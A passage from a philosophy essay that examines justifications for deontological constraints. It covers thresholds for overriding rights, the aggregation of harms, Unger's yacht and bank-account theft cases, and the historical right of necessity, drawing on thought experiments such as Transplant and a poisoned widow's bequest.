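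Kamm replies, roughly, that a being whom others may sacrifice for the sake of a larger number is a less important kind of being. If a surgeon could rightly kill the young man to save the five, she could also rightly kill any of the five later to save others. A utilitarian may not be persuaded, because he could say with equal confidence that people whom we must leave to die are less important.

A better reply may be that, in Transplant, how savable you are depends on how many others are dying with you. A patient who needs a heart and is alone in the ward gains nothing from permission to kill, because the surgeon would only be exchanging one life for another. He becomes savable in this way when other patients arrive who need the same donor's lungs and kidneys. That is an odd status to attribute to him as an individual, whereas the young man's protection does not depend on who else is in the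 building. A utilitarian can answer that everyone always has the status of counting equally in the total, but that only restates utilitarianism.

Nagel noticed a different problem. The argument seems to be that people are inviolable because it would be better if they were, but the fact that life after death would be good doesn't prove that it exists. He thought such reasoning might be acceptable in ethics, since its conclusion is a moral claim and not a factual one. This may be true, but the argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that people are inviolable.

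### Contractualism

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known contractualist theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle because of what it would do to them or to others as individuals, but they can't add their objections together. In an example of his that Chappell and Meissner quote, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To save him from an hour of severe pain, we would have to interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying. No viewer's objection to the interruption is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to the pain, so we must help him, however many viewers there are.

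Refusing to add up objections can have strange results. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, we can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. If we compare people one at a time, we should choose the year. But Derek Parfit, whose argument Chappell and Meissner also report, imagines making this choice once for each member. Choosing the year every time gives everyone one extra year, while choosing the minute every time gives everyone more than a million extra minutes, or about two years. Contractualists can reply that they would choose differently if they knew the choice would recur, but Parfit thinks fundamental principles should not depend on this. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that a theory that starts from individuals can still let numbers count to some extent.

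Scanlon's refusal to add up different people's objections doesn't help the young man in Transplant much. He objects to a principle that allows the operation because he would die, and each patient objects to a principle that forbids it because he would die without it. Their objections seem equally strong, and Scanlon lets numbers break ties. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two, she should save two, since otherwise the additional person could complain that his presence had made no difference. By the same reasoning, it seems the surgeon should operate.

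To avoid this, a contractualist has to show that the young man's objection is stronger than any of the patients'. The contractualist can say that everyone has a powerful reason to want control over what happens to their own body. The patients do not lose that control if the surgeon refuses to operate, because they never had any control over the young man's organs. This is plausible, but the argument now depends mostly on the idea that the young man's body belongs to him, and a critic will say that contractualism has merely restated that idea.

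Scanlon's defence is that the surgeon must be able to justify herself to the young man, and she can't do this by telling him that five lives outnumber his. Korsgaard (1993) thinks that even calling such duties "side-constraints" concedes too much to consequentialists, because the term makes the duties sound like restrictions on how we may bring about good results. She rejects the assumption that the business of morality is to bring something about.

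### What the money cases reveal

All five justifications protect the young man in Transplant, though some must be supplemented to do so. They give different results in Bequest and Account.

| Justification | Transplant | Bequest | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness of persons | Wrong, since he gets nothing in return | Wrong, since she gets nothing in return | Wrong only if taking money he never misses counts as a loss to him |
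| Doing and allowing | Wrong, since the surgeon kills | Wrong, since the poisoner kills | Wrong only if the money belongs to him |
| Traditional double effect | Unclear, since the surgeon needs only organs | Clearly wrong, since the plan needs her death | Wrong only if taking his money is itself the harm |
| Means principle | Especially wrong, since the surgeon uses his body | Wrong, but on Quinn's view less so, since she is mainly in the way | Wrong only if using his property counts as using him |
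| Inviolability | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong only if a person's status extends to property |
| Contractualism | Wrong if control over his body strengthens his objection | Wrong for the same reason, and perhaps more clearly | Doubtful even if the money is his |

In Bequest, the poisoner needs only the widow's death, and her body is of no use to anyone. So the traditional doctrine of double effect, which was hard to apply to Transplant, easily rules out the poisoning.

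Quinn's version has the opposite result. The widow is merely in the way, so the poisoner is more like the explorers in the cave than like the surgeon, and his act should be easier to justify than the surgeon's. This is hard to believe, since few people would think better of a poisoner because he did not need to use his victim's body. Quinn's distinction may matter less than he thought, or it may matter mainly when the victim is physically blocking an escape. The widow is in the way only because she is alive and has a right to change her will. Killing her to stop her from using that right shows as little respect for her authority over her own affairs as forging her signature would, and it also takes her life.

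Now suppose there is no poison. The widow starts choking at dinner, and a guest who could easily save her sits still so that the charity will inherit. He doesn't do harm in Woollard's sense, but he aims at her death, and most people would think him nearly as bad as a murderer. Quinn discussed a similar case, in which doctors leave some patients untreated to learn from watching the disease develop. Anyone who relies only on the difference between doing and allowing can condemn the guest only for failing to perform an easy rescue, which seems too mild. The means principle and double effect do better here.

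Contractualists may find Bequest easier than Transplant, because nobody knows which children the widow's money would save. Suppose it would protect 200,000 children, 200 of whom would otherwise die. Before anyone falls ill, each child can complain only of losing a one in 1,000 chance of rescue, while the widow can complain of certain death. Her objection is much stronger, even without any appeal to special authority over her body. But contractualists disagree about whether to discount objections by the probability of harm, since 200 of the children will die if she is spared, and each will lose as much as she would have.

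The thief in Account uses no one. He needs only the money, and he would be happy for the bank to replace it the next morning. If the billionaire never notices, it is not clear that he is worse off, so his objection has to be that the thief took his property, whatever the effect on his life. Most of the justifications therefore cover the theft only if a person's claim includes their property, and none shows that it does. Accepting the separateness of persons doesn't settle this question. Mazor notes that Nozick and the political philosopher Cécile Fabre both accept it, but Nozick rejects redistributive taxation, while Fabre would in principle allow the redistribution of income and some body parts.

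Contractualism is the exception, because it may permit the theft even if the money is the billionaire's. A million dollars is a thousandth of his fortune, and losing it seems much less bad for him than losing a one in 1,000 chance of rescue would be for a child. He can object that nobody could feel secure if any stranger might take their savings, and that a tax would raise the money with less anxiety. Those are good reasons to prefer a tax, but if there is no such tax, it is hard to see how he could reasonably expect the children to accept them.

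The doctrine of doing and allowing depends on ownership. Woollard discusses a case of McMahan's in which your accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10 per cent of your income to save lives in a remote, poor village. You tell him not to. You have acted, and people will die as a result, but Woollard thinks you have merely allowed them to die, because the money was yours. If it had belonged to the villagers, you would have harmed them.

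The same applies to a billionaire who discovers the transfer in Account and cancels it in time. If the fortune is his, he is only declining to help, but if the children already have a claim to part of it, he is taking away what would have kept them alive. We have to know whose money it is before we can say who is doing harm, so we can't show that the money is his by saying that the thief does harm while the billionaire merely allows it. Woollard thinks that at least a person's body clearly belongs to them. She also thinks that your car can be yours even if you must use it to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital and the journey will seriously damage it.

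## How many lives would override a right

If any of these justifications succeeds, saving five lives is not enough to justify killing the young man in Transplant. That leaves open whether saving a million would be enough, and deontologists disagree about it.

### Absolutism and its cost

An absolutist thinks that no number of lives is enough. Kant took this view, and endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". On Rawling's account, absolutists hold that your reason not to kill an innocent person has infinite strength, so nothing can outweigh it.

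The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology gives the example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist has to forbid the torture in all three cases, and many people think this alone refutes absolutism.

Giving a right infinite strength also causes trouble when the outcome is uncertain. A billionth of an infinite weight is still infinite, so an absolutist who multiplied strength by probability could never drive to work, since he might hit a pedestrian. He can avoid this by limiting the constraint to intentional killing, but the problem remains for a police marksman who shoots to kill a suspected bomber, because there is always some chance that the man is innocent.

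Some philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider torturing the innocent to avert a disaster, and Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality and we simply act. Others say the torture would be wrong but we should praise the torturer. The encyclopedia entry calls these answers evasive, which seems fair, because someone who could stop the device still has to decide and wants to know which decision is right.

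### Two kinds of threshold

Threshold deontology is the view that constraints hold until the harm to be prevented is great enough, and then give way. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is its best-known defender. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) summarises Moore's view as saying that you may not kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that you may, and perhaps must, if the number is large enough. Nagel once suggested fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to justify a killing.

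We can state the threshold in two main ways. Let S be the number of people an act saves and H the number it kills.

- Fixed threshold: the killing is permissible only if S > T.
- Ratio: the killing is permissible only if S > k × H.

With one victim, the two rules give the same result whenever T and k are equal, but their results can differ when there are more victims. Suppose the poisoner in Bequest can kill the widow only by poisoning a soup that she and four guests will eat. The table uses the highest of GiveWell's four costs per life saved, at which one million dollars saves about 180 people.

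| Case | Killed | Saved | T = 50 | k = 50 | T = 1,000 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 1 | 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bequest, $1 million | 1 | 180 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bequest with the soup, $1 million | 5 | 180 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bequest, $10 million | 1 | 1,800 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

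The fixed rule looks crude here. If T is 50, it would let the poisoner kill 179 people to save 180. It would also forbid killing one person to save two but permit killing a hundred to save two hundred, although the second case is the first repeated a hundred times.

Ordinary people seem to judge by the ratio of people killed to people saved. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments in which Harry can save people from a terrorist attack, but only with a plan that kills one or more bystanders. Participants rated how confident they were that he should go ahead, from −5 to 5. Most were confident that he should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. The average rating hardly changed when the ratio stayed at one to two but the numbers rose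 to 10 and 20, and then to 100 and 200.

Nelkin and colleagues take this as evidence that people reason like threshold deontologists. Their notes suggest another explanation, which is that participants told an outcome is certain often privately doubt it. Suppose someone thinks Harry's plan has a 60 per cent chance of saving anybody. Then, on average, killing 99 people would save 60 in the first case, killing one would save 1.2 in the second, and killing one would save 60 in the third. A plain utilitarian with these doubts would be confident that Harry should not act in the first case, hesitant in the second and confident that he should act in the third, as the participants were.

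The experiments also suggest how a ratio could account for risk. In another scenario, a rocket would destroy a missile that is about to kill five people, but the rocket might kill others. The researchers varied the danger while keeping the expected number of deaths at one, for example by replacing one certain death with a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred people. Answers depended only on the expected number saved divided by the expected number killed. If k is 50 in Bequest, the poisoner may go ahead when the nephew has a 50 per cent chance of getting the will overturned, since the poisoning would still save 90 people on average. If the charity had only one chance in four of keeping the money, the poisoning would save 45 on average, and he may not poison the widow.

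### What a threshold costs in dollars

Because the price of saving a life is roughly known, any threshold can be converted into a sum of money. At $5,500 a life, a threshold of 50 lives protects people who leave the charity less than $275,000, and a threshold of 1,000 protects people who leave it less than $5.5 million. A threshold of a million lives would correspond to $11 billion if we doubled the price to allow for the cheapest opportunities running out, though the real price would probably rise further. A threshold therefore gives the widow less protection from being poisoned the richer she is, and it protects her doctor, who has the same right to life, only because the doctor's estate is smaller.

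Threshold deontologists had rarer cases than this in mind. Cook (2017) argues in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* that a threshold has to be high for a theory to count as deontological, and that absolutists and moderates will therefore almost always agree about what to do. He quotes Moore's claim that almost no decision a real interrogator faces will reach the threshold for torturing an innocent person. That may be true of interrogators, but preventable deaths from malaria are common, and anyone about to cut a large gift to a malaria charity out of a will is in the widow's position.

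A threshold deontologist could raise the number of lives needed to override a right, but then he has to let more people die in a real emergency. He could instead appeal to Nagel's condition that the killing must be the only way to prevent the evil, since the poisoner could raise money honestly. But if children are still dying for lack of funds after the poisoner has raised all he can, honest fundraising will not save the 180 whom the widow's million would save. Nagel's other condition, that the case for breaking a restriction must be "extremely certain" as well as overwhelmingly strong, is more helpful. A poisoner who relies on statistical estimates, an unsigned will and his own secrecy is nowhere near certain. This condition protects real widows very well, but it does not protect the widow in the example, because there we can stipulate that the poisoner is certain.

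Thresholds may also depend on which right is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sliding-scale" version, on which the threshold for stepping on a snail is lower than the one for stepping on a baby. The philosopher Samantha Brennan, quoted by Cook, thinks much less must be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than killing him. The threshold for theft is presumably lower than the one for murder. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, accepts theft that averts very bad results. Options may have thresholds too. If so, a billionaire could have a duty to give his money away because so many lives depend on it, whether or not anyone else may take it.

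### Is any number arbitrary?

Nobody has explained why the threshold should be 50 rather than 49 or 500. Alexander objects that thresholds are, in the words of a reply to him, "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and that deontologists adopt them only to escape counterexamples.

Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, develops the complaint most fully. Terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless you murder someone. In Act 1 there is one hostage, in Act 2 there are two, and so on up to Act 400, in which the hostages are the people on board a hijacked plane. Suppose that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. Ellis argues that a threshold deontologist then seems committed to four claims that can't all be true:

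1. At some number, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

One might deny the second claim by saying that a wise person can judge where the line falls. Ellis calls this a bluff, because judgment must be based on something and nobody has said what. One might instead say that there is a correct number we can't discover. Ellis finds this bizarre, because it's hard to see what further fact we could learn about 27 deaths that would explain why the line fell at Act 27.

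Alexander adds two uncomfortable consequences. Suppose the threshold is 50, so that you may kill someone only to save more than 50 people, and a gang will blow up a building with 50 people in it unless you kill Dana. You may not kill her, but if a courier then walks into the building, you may, or even must. Worse, if no courier turns up, you could lure a stranger inside. The stranger would come to no harm, since killing Dana would save everyone in the building, and you would have made killing her permissible by putting the stranger in danger.

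The simplest answer to the second problem is to ignore anyone the agent endangered in order to reach the threshold, since we often refuse to let people rely on an excuse they engineered. But this doesn't cover every case, because in Bequest the number can rise without anyone doing wrong. Suppose the widow's gift would save 40 people, and a stranger promises to match every dollar the charity inherits. Her death would now save 80, so if the threshold is between 40 and 80, the stranger's promise removes her protection.

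### Vague lines and heavy weights

The most popular reply to the first problem is that the line is vague. Adding hairs one at a time to a bald man's head eventually makes him hairy, though no single hair does. In the same way, killing Dana might be clearly wrong with two people in the building, clearly permissible with a million, and neither clearly wrong nor clearly permissible in between, so that adding the courier never turns a wrong killing into a permissible one.

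Ellis accepts that wrongness might come in degrees but thinks this doesn't help. A vague range needs a justification just as a precise number does, and he sees no more reason for a range of 50 to 60 than for one of 7 to 20. We can say roughly where red turns into orange because people agree about colours, but there is no such agreement about killing. The participants in the Harry experiment were divided at two lives, Nagel mentioned fifty, and Rawling's example of a calamity involves thousands. Ellis thinks that even universal agreement would not settle the matter, since a whole society can be wrong about morality.

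This objection is strong, but it applies to more theories than the one Ellis targets. A utilitarian also uses the ratio rule, with k equal to one, which looks like the natural choice only if you already believe that killing someone is no worse than letting someone die. An absolutist in effect makes k infinite. Both need a reason for their choice of k, and one and infinity are not better justified than fifty just because they are simpler. The threshold deontologist has no principle that picks out his number, but he can fairly say that he is surer about the two ends of Ellis's series than about any principle. Ellis concedes that the middle ground may seem more certain than the theories on either side of it.

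According to Cook, Moore compares a threshold to the top of a dam. The water rises for a long time before any spills over, and the last drop is no different from the others. Likewise, the courier's life matters no more than the other 50, and all 51 count towards the total. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), his reply to Alexander, Moore argues that when obligations conflict, the most stringent one prevails. If the obligation to rescue people becomes more stringent as their number grows, it will eventually exceed the obligation not to kill Dana. The threshold is the point where this happens, so nobody has to add it to the theory separately.

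Rawling's description of reasons has the same effect. If your reason not to kill has a finite strength C, and your reason to save each person has strength v, then you may kill to save S people when S × v is greater than C, so the threshold is C divided by v.

Ellis would object that we can't compare C with v because they have no common unit, since the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences. But we often compare reasons without a common unit. In Rawling's example, someone has to break a trivial promise to take up a great career opportunity. Surely she should break it, although no unit measures both promises and careers. The example shows that such comparisons are possible, though it does not give us the value of C.

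Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina criticize standard economic analysis, which approves of any rule whose total benefits exceed its costs. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, they propose adding constraints to it through mathematical threshold functions. Such a function could combine the two rules above, so that S has to exceed T + k × H. This formula fits ordinary judgments better than either rule alone, but it requires defending two numbers instead of one. Economists might not mind, since they already have to put a value on a life when they assess a new road. Ellis similarly suggests that we think of moral requirements as we think of laws, which have aims. The aim of a speed limit determines roughly where it should be, and within that range a legislator may pick a number arbitrarily.

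Another worry is that a theory with finite weights is only consequentialism with an extra penalty for killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that the sliding-scale version may give exactly the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives special weight to the agent's own acts. This seems right, but the theory still forbids you to kill Dana to prevent five murders, because only your own killings would carry the penalty. It does give up the idea that her right stands outside the calculation.

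### Can we add up different people's losses?

Anyone who sets a threshold assumes that 51 deaths are worse than 50. The American philosopher John Taurek denied this in 1977. He argued that each person who dies loses one life and nobody suffers the combined loss. If he could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance.

If Taurek is right, the poisoner can't justify himself by the number of children he saves, whether 180 or 180,000. Taurek's view would give absolutists the explanation they need, but it has an unacceptable implication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, if a trolley were heading for one person, on this view we would have no reason not to turn it towards five. Some philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, which would give the group of five better odds than the one. Many deontologists would save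 the five, because they think each extra person's life ought to make a difference.

Scanlon's transmitter-room case supports a more limited doubt. Someone can agree that we should interrupt the match to help Jones, however many people are watching, and still think we should free five people in Jones's position before freeing one.

Limited aggregation, which Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have defended in different forms, fits both judgments. Roughly, we find the strongest individual claim, set aside any competing claim that is trivial in comparison, and add up the rest. Saving a life takes priority over curing any number of headaches. It might not take priority over saving a thousand people from losing both legs, because that loss is serious enough to count against a death.

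The method can produce a circular ranking. Saving a thousand people's legs may outweigh saving one life, and preventing a million broken arms may outweigh saving those legs. But if a broken arm is trivial next to a death, saving the one life outweighs preventing the million broken arms. Each judgment seems reasonable, but together they leave no best choice among the three.

Recent formal work shows that this difficulty is hard to avoid. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, considers two modest principles. The first gives a large gain for a very badly off person priority over tiny losses to any number of well-off people. The second gives large enough gains for some fixed number of people priority over one person's small loss.

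Suppose there are 21 badly off people and 693 well-off ones. Following the first principle, we give one badly off person 10 units of welfare by taking 0.1 from every well-off person. We do this for all 21, so each well-off person loses 2.1. Suppose the second principle allows us to take 1 unit from someone in order to give 2 units each to three others. We do this to every badly off person 11 times, choosing three new well-off people each time, so that each of the 693 benefits exactly once. Each badly off person has now gained 10 and lost 11, and each well-off person has gained 2 and lost 2.1. We judged each step to be an improvement, but everyone is worse off than at the start.

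Sakamoto proves that no consistent ranking of outcomes satisfies both principles and also prefers whatever is better for everybody. Voorhoeve responds by giving up the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Sakamoto instead changes the second principle, so that the gains must go to a fixed proportion of the population rather than a fixed number. This removes the conflict because we can no longer divide the well-off into enough separate groups. But the value of helping three thousand people would then depend on how many others exist, even if those others are unaffected. The conflict also returns if we require that copying the whole population never changes the verdict and that evening out welfare never makes things worse.

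### Why numbers may count for aid and not for harm

Limited aggregation doesn't protect the young man in Transplant or the widow in Bequest. Their deaths are no worse than those of the patients or the children, so we may add up the deaths of the patients or the children as usual. Sakamoto notes that his second principle, applied repeatedly, would impose a severe sacrifice on one person for the sake of many, and he mentions the survival lottery as an example of the problem. He suggests restricting the cases to which the principle applies.

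A deontologist can draw a different restriction. When you decide who gets your spare drug, everyone who needs it is asking for the same kind of thing, and nobody has a prior claim to it. Each person's need is a reason to help, so you have more reason to help five people than one. The young man claims that his organs are not available to be shared out. Another patient adds a request for help but gives nobody a claim to his heart. So someone can consistently send her donations wherever they save the most lives and refuse to poison a widow to benefit the same charity.

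This makes the position consistent, but absolutism becomes harder to defend. If a million deaths are far worse than five when you decide whom to help, they are still far worse when preventing them would violate a single right, and it is hard to see why the difference should have no effect. An absolutist has to say that the right excludes the larger number from consideration instead of outweighing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces this idea to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that some reasons deprive other reasons of their normal force. A juror, for example, must ignore the fact that convicting an innocent man would calm the town, however much good that would do, and she misunderstands her job if she weighs it against the evidence.

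The analogy explains why the surgeon should not even consider how many patients she could save. But most people would expect the juror to reconsider if the conviction would stop a nuclear bomb. Anyone who agrees accepts that the exclusion has a limit, though the example doesn't show where it is.

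## Whether wealth is protected as strongly as the body

If a right can be overridden to save enough lives, it should take fewer lives to override a right over money than a right over one's heart. Thomson's judgments fit this idea, since she thinks strangers may break open your box to get medicine for a dying child but may not kill you to save the child. But a box and a dose of medicine cost little. A million dollars may have taken its owner years to earn, and some philosophers think that taking it is much like taking part of the owner.

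### A yacht and a bank account

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, describes two cases in which someone costs a billionaire a million dollars or more. In Yacht, you work on his waterfront estate and see a woman in the waves who will soon drown. A hurricane is less than an hour away. You can reach her only in the billionaire's motor yacht, and to bring her back you must take it through a channel that will do a few million dollars' worth of damage. You don't have his permission, taking the yacht is illegal, and you can't afford much of the repair bill, which will be over a million dollars after insurance. You take the yacht and save her.

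In Account, you work for a firm that manages a billionaire's money. He gives to fashionable charities but does hardly anything for the world's neediest people. You move a million dollars of his to UNICEF in many small anonymous contributions. He will never notice, and you will never be able to pay him back, because you already give UNICEF most of your own money. This saves 10,000 children who would otherwise have died within months.

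Unger reports that most people approve of taking the yacht but condemn moving the money. This is puzzling, since the yacht's owner loses at least as much and is put to more trouble, and only one person is saved. Unger's estimate of $100 to save a life is very low, but even by GiveWell's estimates the million dollars would save about 180 to 290 children.

"Most people" here means most of the people Unger asked. According to his note, they were students, colleagues and friends, and he asked them informally and unsystematically. He had hoped for proper experiments, but a psychologist at his university could not find a graduate student willing to run them. He therefore puts little weight on any one report and relies on the pattern across many cases. The people he asked may not react as others do, so readers may want to compare each verdict with their own.

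### Ruling out the obvious explanations

The accountant steals, while the employee only uses the yacht without permission. To test whether this difference matters, Unger imagines a tycoon who owns a valuable antique key. A bomb will kill dozens of people unless someone uses the key to open the door in front of it. Using the key will reduce its value by more than a million dollars, and the tycoon refuses to part with it. In this case, called Key, you pick his pocket, and most people approve even though this is plainly stealing.

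The accountant also secretly betrays a client. So does the rescuer in Small Marina, a handwriting expert whom a yacht's owner has often paid and who has promised him complete honesty. A guard won't release the yacht without a slip signed by the owner, so the expert steals a blank slip, forges the signature and saves the swimmer. Most people still approve. Complex Account involves no betrayal or secrecy. A student delivering sandwiches to the accountants' office moves the million and immediately announces it. He has divided it among ten charities in a way that prevents the owner from properly recovering more than one dollar from each. Most people condemn him.

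Two cases count against the suggestions that it is worse to take money than to take things, or worse to take something that one must first exchange for medicine. In Large Deposit, an employee saves a swimmer by writing a cheque on his employer's account to hire a yacht, knowing that the employer will lose over a million dollars of the deposit. Most people approve. In Yacht Ferry, an employee takes the billionaire's yacht to a poor country while its owner is away and uses it to carry supplies through rocky straits. He saves several hundred people and does over a million dollars' worth of damage, and most people condemn him. Yacht Ferry also counts against the doctrine of double effect as an explanation, because the damage is only a side effect, as it is in Yacht, yet people react as they do to Account.

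The differences might still matter in combination. Unger lists fourteen features of Yacht that Account lacks, such as physical closeness, an emergency, and being the only possible rescuer. African Earthquake has thirteen of them. An anthropology student is living in a remote African village when an earthquake injures most of its people. Unhurt, he flies home to find the medicine they urgently need. After trying every legal way to get it to them, he takes a billionaire's private jet, lands in a field near the village and saves many people, at a cost to the owner of over a million dollars. Most people condemn the student. The case lacks the fourteenth feature because he steals the jet, but Key suggests that stealing doesn't explain the difference.

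### Futility thinking

The explanation that Unger prefers concerns the people in need who will die whatever the agent does. He thinks that we usually reason like this:

1. Some people are in great need, so there is strong reason to help them.
2. Whatever I do, very many people like them will suffer anyway.
3. I now think of them mainly as members of an overwhelming group.
4. Helping a few of them seems like taking a drop out of the sea.
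5. So there is no strong reason to help, and it is fine to keep my own money and wrong to take anyone else's.

He calls this "futility thinking" and considers it a fallacy, because a child you save gains just as much however many others die. We don't think this way when we see a woman drowning. We see one person in trouble rather than a tiny fraction of all those in need, so we judge correctly that saving her matters more than a yacht.

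Unger tests this with an imaginary world in which almost everybody lives decently. You discover a village in the Amazon where ten people will die within a month from a disease that an existing medicine can prevent. Nobody believes you, so you take a million dollars from a billionaire's account and save them. Most people approve. They also approve if you discover three such villages and can save the ten people in only one. If there are three hundred villages and you can still save only ten people, most people condemn the theft, especially if they hear this version first. The theft and the benefit are the same in all three versions, and only the number of people who die anyway changes, from none to 20 to 2,990.

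This is his best evidence because it isolates the feature he thinks is responsible. Another of his cases, Key Call, is harder for his theory to explain. Lunatics have planted bombs in ten busy airports, and by stealing a billionaire's key you can learn where one of the bombs is. You save several people while many die elsewhere. Nobody's need is in plain view and most of the deaths will happen anyway, so futility thinking should lead people to condemn the theft, but they approve. Unger answers that dramatic trouble also overcomes futility thinking. The trouble need not involve villains, since people also approve of seizing a billionaire's machine to get rid of an explosive meteor. This may be true, but each addition makes the theory harder to refute. When people approve, Unger can point to visibility or drama, and when they disapprove, as in African Earthquake, he can say that radio reports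 of thousands of other villages made this one less vivid.

Unger himself also weakens the charge of error. Feldman (1998), reviewing the book in *Living High and Letting Die*, says its last chapter makes the truth of a moral judgment depend on the standards speakers are using, so it is correct to say in ordinary conversation that you may throw away a UNICEF appeal. Feldman thinks this undermines the rest of the book. If he is right, someone who condemns the accountant in ordinary conversation may not be mistaken either.

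### From a fortune to a foot

After considering only losses that are far from serious, Unger turns to the body with a case he calls the Foot. Sixty people have caught a fatal disease from rat bites. A man reading the sports pages in a nearby park has a rare body chemistry, and an antidote made from one of his feet would save them all. He refuses to give it up, so you knock him out and cut it off. Most people condemn this, although they approve of turning a trolley away from six people and killing one. Yet cutting off the foot does less harm, since the man lives, and it saves ten times as many people.

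To explain this, Unger adds options. In Switches and Skates, a trolley will kill six people unless you turn it towards three others, derail it with a second trolley and kill the two people inside that one, or use a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. Most people approve of using the skater, since only one person dies. When Unger removes the first two options, most people condemn the same act. But when they see the two versions side by side, everyone agrees the acts are morally equal.

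The verdicts conflict, so we must reject one of them. Unger thinks that we tend to divide people into those who have a problem and those who don't, and resist making an outsider bear the burden of solving it. In his view, the extra options lead us to see everybody as sharing the same problem, and so to judge more clearly. He considers the opposite theory, that the extra options confuse us into caring only about the total damage. He responds with a case in which the trolley would crush only the skater's foot. Nearly everyone then approves in the four-option version, and he finds it hard to believe that this is fanaticism.

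Kamm, who has written an essay on Unger's treatment of harm, rejects his method. She thinks a feature can matter in one setting and not in another, so Unger can't dismiss it everywhere because it seems to make no difference in one pair of cases. She also thinks an extra option can change what is permissible. Suppose you may turn a trolley towards a man, which would kill him, but you could instead stop it by pushing him against it, and he would lose a leg. Kamm thinks you may push him, because losing a leg is better for him than the death you could otherwise permissibly cause. If you couldn't turn the trolley, she thinks you may not push him.

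Her principle does not justify using the skater, who would be safe under all the other options. But a defender of rights can use it to explain the reactions. People rightly see that extra options sometimes make a forbidden act permissible, but they wrongly apply this to the skater, who has nothing to gain. Unger's evidence can't settle which explanation is right, since he admits that people's answers depend on which case they hear first.

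One half of his argument could be right and the other wrong. Anyone who comes to approve of the accountant but still objects to cutting off the foot thinks the body is more strongly protected than wealth, which is a coherent position with a long history.

### The right of necessity

Medieval lawyers had already discussed whether a starving person may take someone else's food. Van Duffel explains in *The Right of Necessity* that twelfth-century theologians at first followed Augustine, who taught that good results can't justify a sin, so it was better to starve than to steal. Some canon lawyers answered that private property was a human invention, and that extreme need temporarily restored the earlier condition in which everybody could use whatever they needed. For about five hundred years, nearly every serious scholar in Christian Europe accepted some version of this right of necessity, but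 it lost support in the eighteenth century.

Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known version in the thirteenth century, in *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need*. He held that people owe their surplus to the poor by natural law. But the same goods cannot help everyone, so each owner, as steward of his own things, decides whom to help. When a need is "manifest and urgent" and there is no other remedy, a person may take what he needs from someone else's property, openly or secretly. This is not theft, because his need makes the thing his own. He may also take it for a neighbour in similar need.

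In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius allowed people to take another's property in an emergency only if there was no other way to escape the danger and the owner was not in equal need. He expected the taker to make restitution if possible. John Locke wrote, in a passage that Pomona College's *Social & Political Philosophy* reprints, that charity gives everyone a title to enough of another's plenty to keep him "from extreme want". The Second Vatican Council later affirmed this right, as the Catholic magazine *America* recalled when people were looting in Port-au-Prince. In 2016 Italy's highest court ruled that a hungry man who took about five dollars' worth of cheese and sausage had committed no crime.

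The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the modern example in 1978. A blizzard catches you while you are backpacking in the mountains. You find a locked cabin, break a window, and shelter there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought that you are justified but still infringe the owner's rights, which is why you owe him compensation.

Aquinas and Feinberg therefore agree that a starving person may take the food but disagree about who owns it. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (Bierson and Sigourney 2023) defends Aquinas, arguing that only his view fits our ordinary norms about keeping and taking, and that in a basic sense things belong to those who need them. One point in favour of his view is that if the bread still belonged to the baker, it is hard to see why he could not snatch it back from a starving man. A point against it is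 that if the cabin's furniture had become yours, it is hard to see why you would owe the cabin's owner for it.

Alejandra Mancilla, a contemporary philosopher, wants to revive the right for the world's poor. She would let people take what they need to live and the means of getting it, such as money or land. According to Van Duffel, she sets three conditions: the need must be basic, the taking must not violate equally important interests, and it must be a last resort. She does not restrict the right to sudden emergencies, because she thinks property rules lose some of their authority when they fail to benefit everyone. Van Duffel wonders how far owners' matching duties go. If owners must not make their goods inaccessible, a person in an area with many burglaries might have to leave the door unlocked, since some of the burglars may be desperate.

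A right of necessity offers another explanation of many of Unger's cases, and one on which people are not confused.

| Case | What most people think, according to Unger | Futility thinking | Right of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | Approve | Fits | Fits |
| Key Call | Approve | Fits only if drama counts | Fits |
| One village or three | Approve | Fits | Fits |
| Account | Condemn | Fits | Fits only if chronic need or other sources of money cancel the right |
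| African Earthquake | Condemn | Fits if the radio made the village less vivid | Does not fit |
| Three hundred villages | Condemn | Fits | Does not fit |

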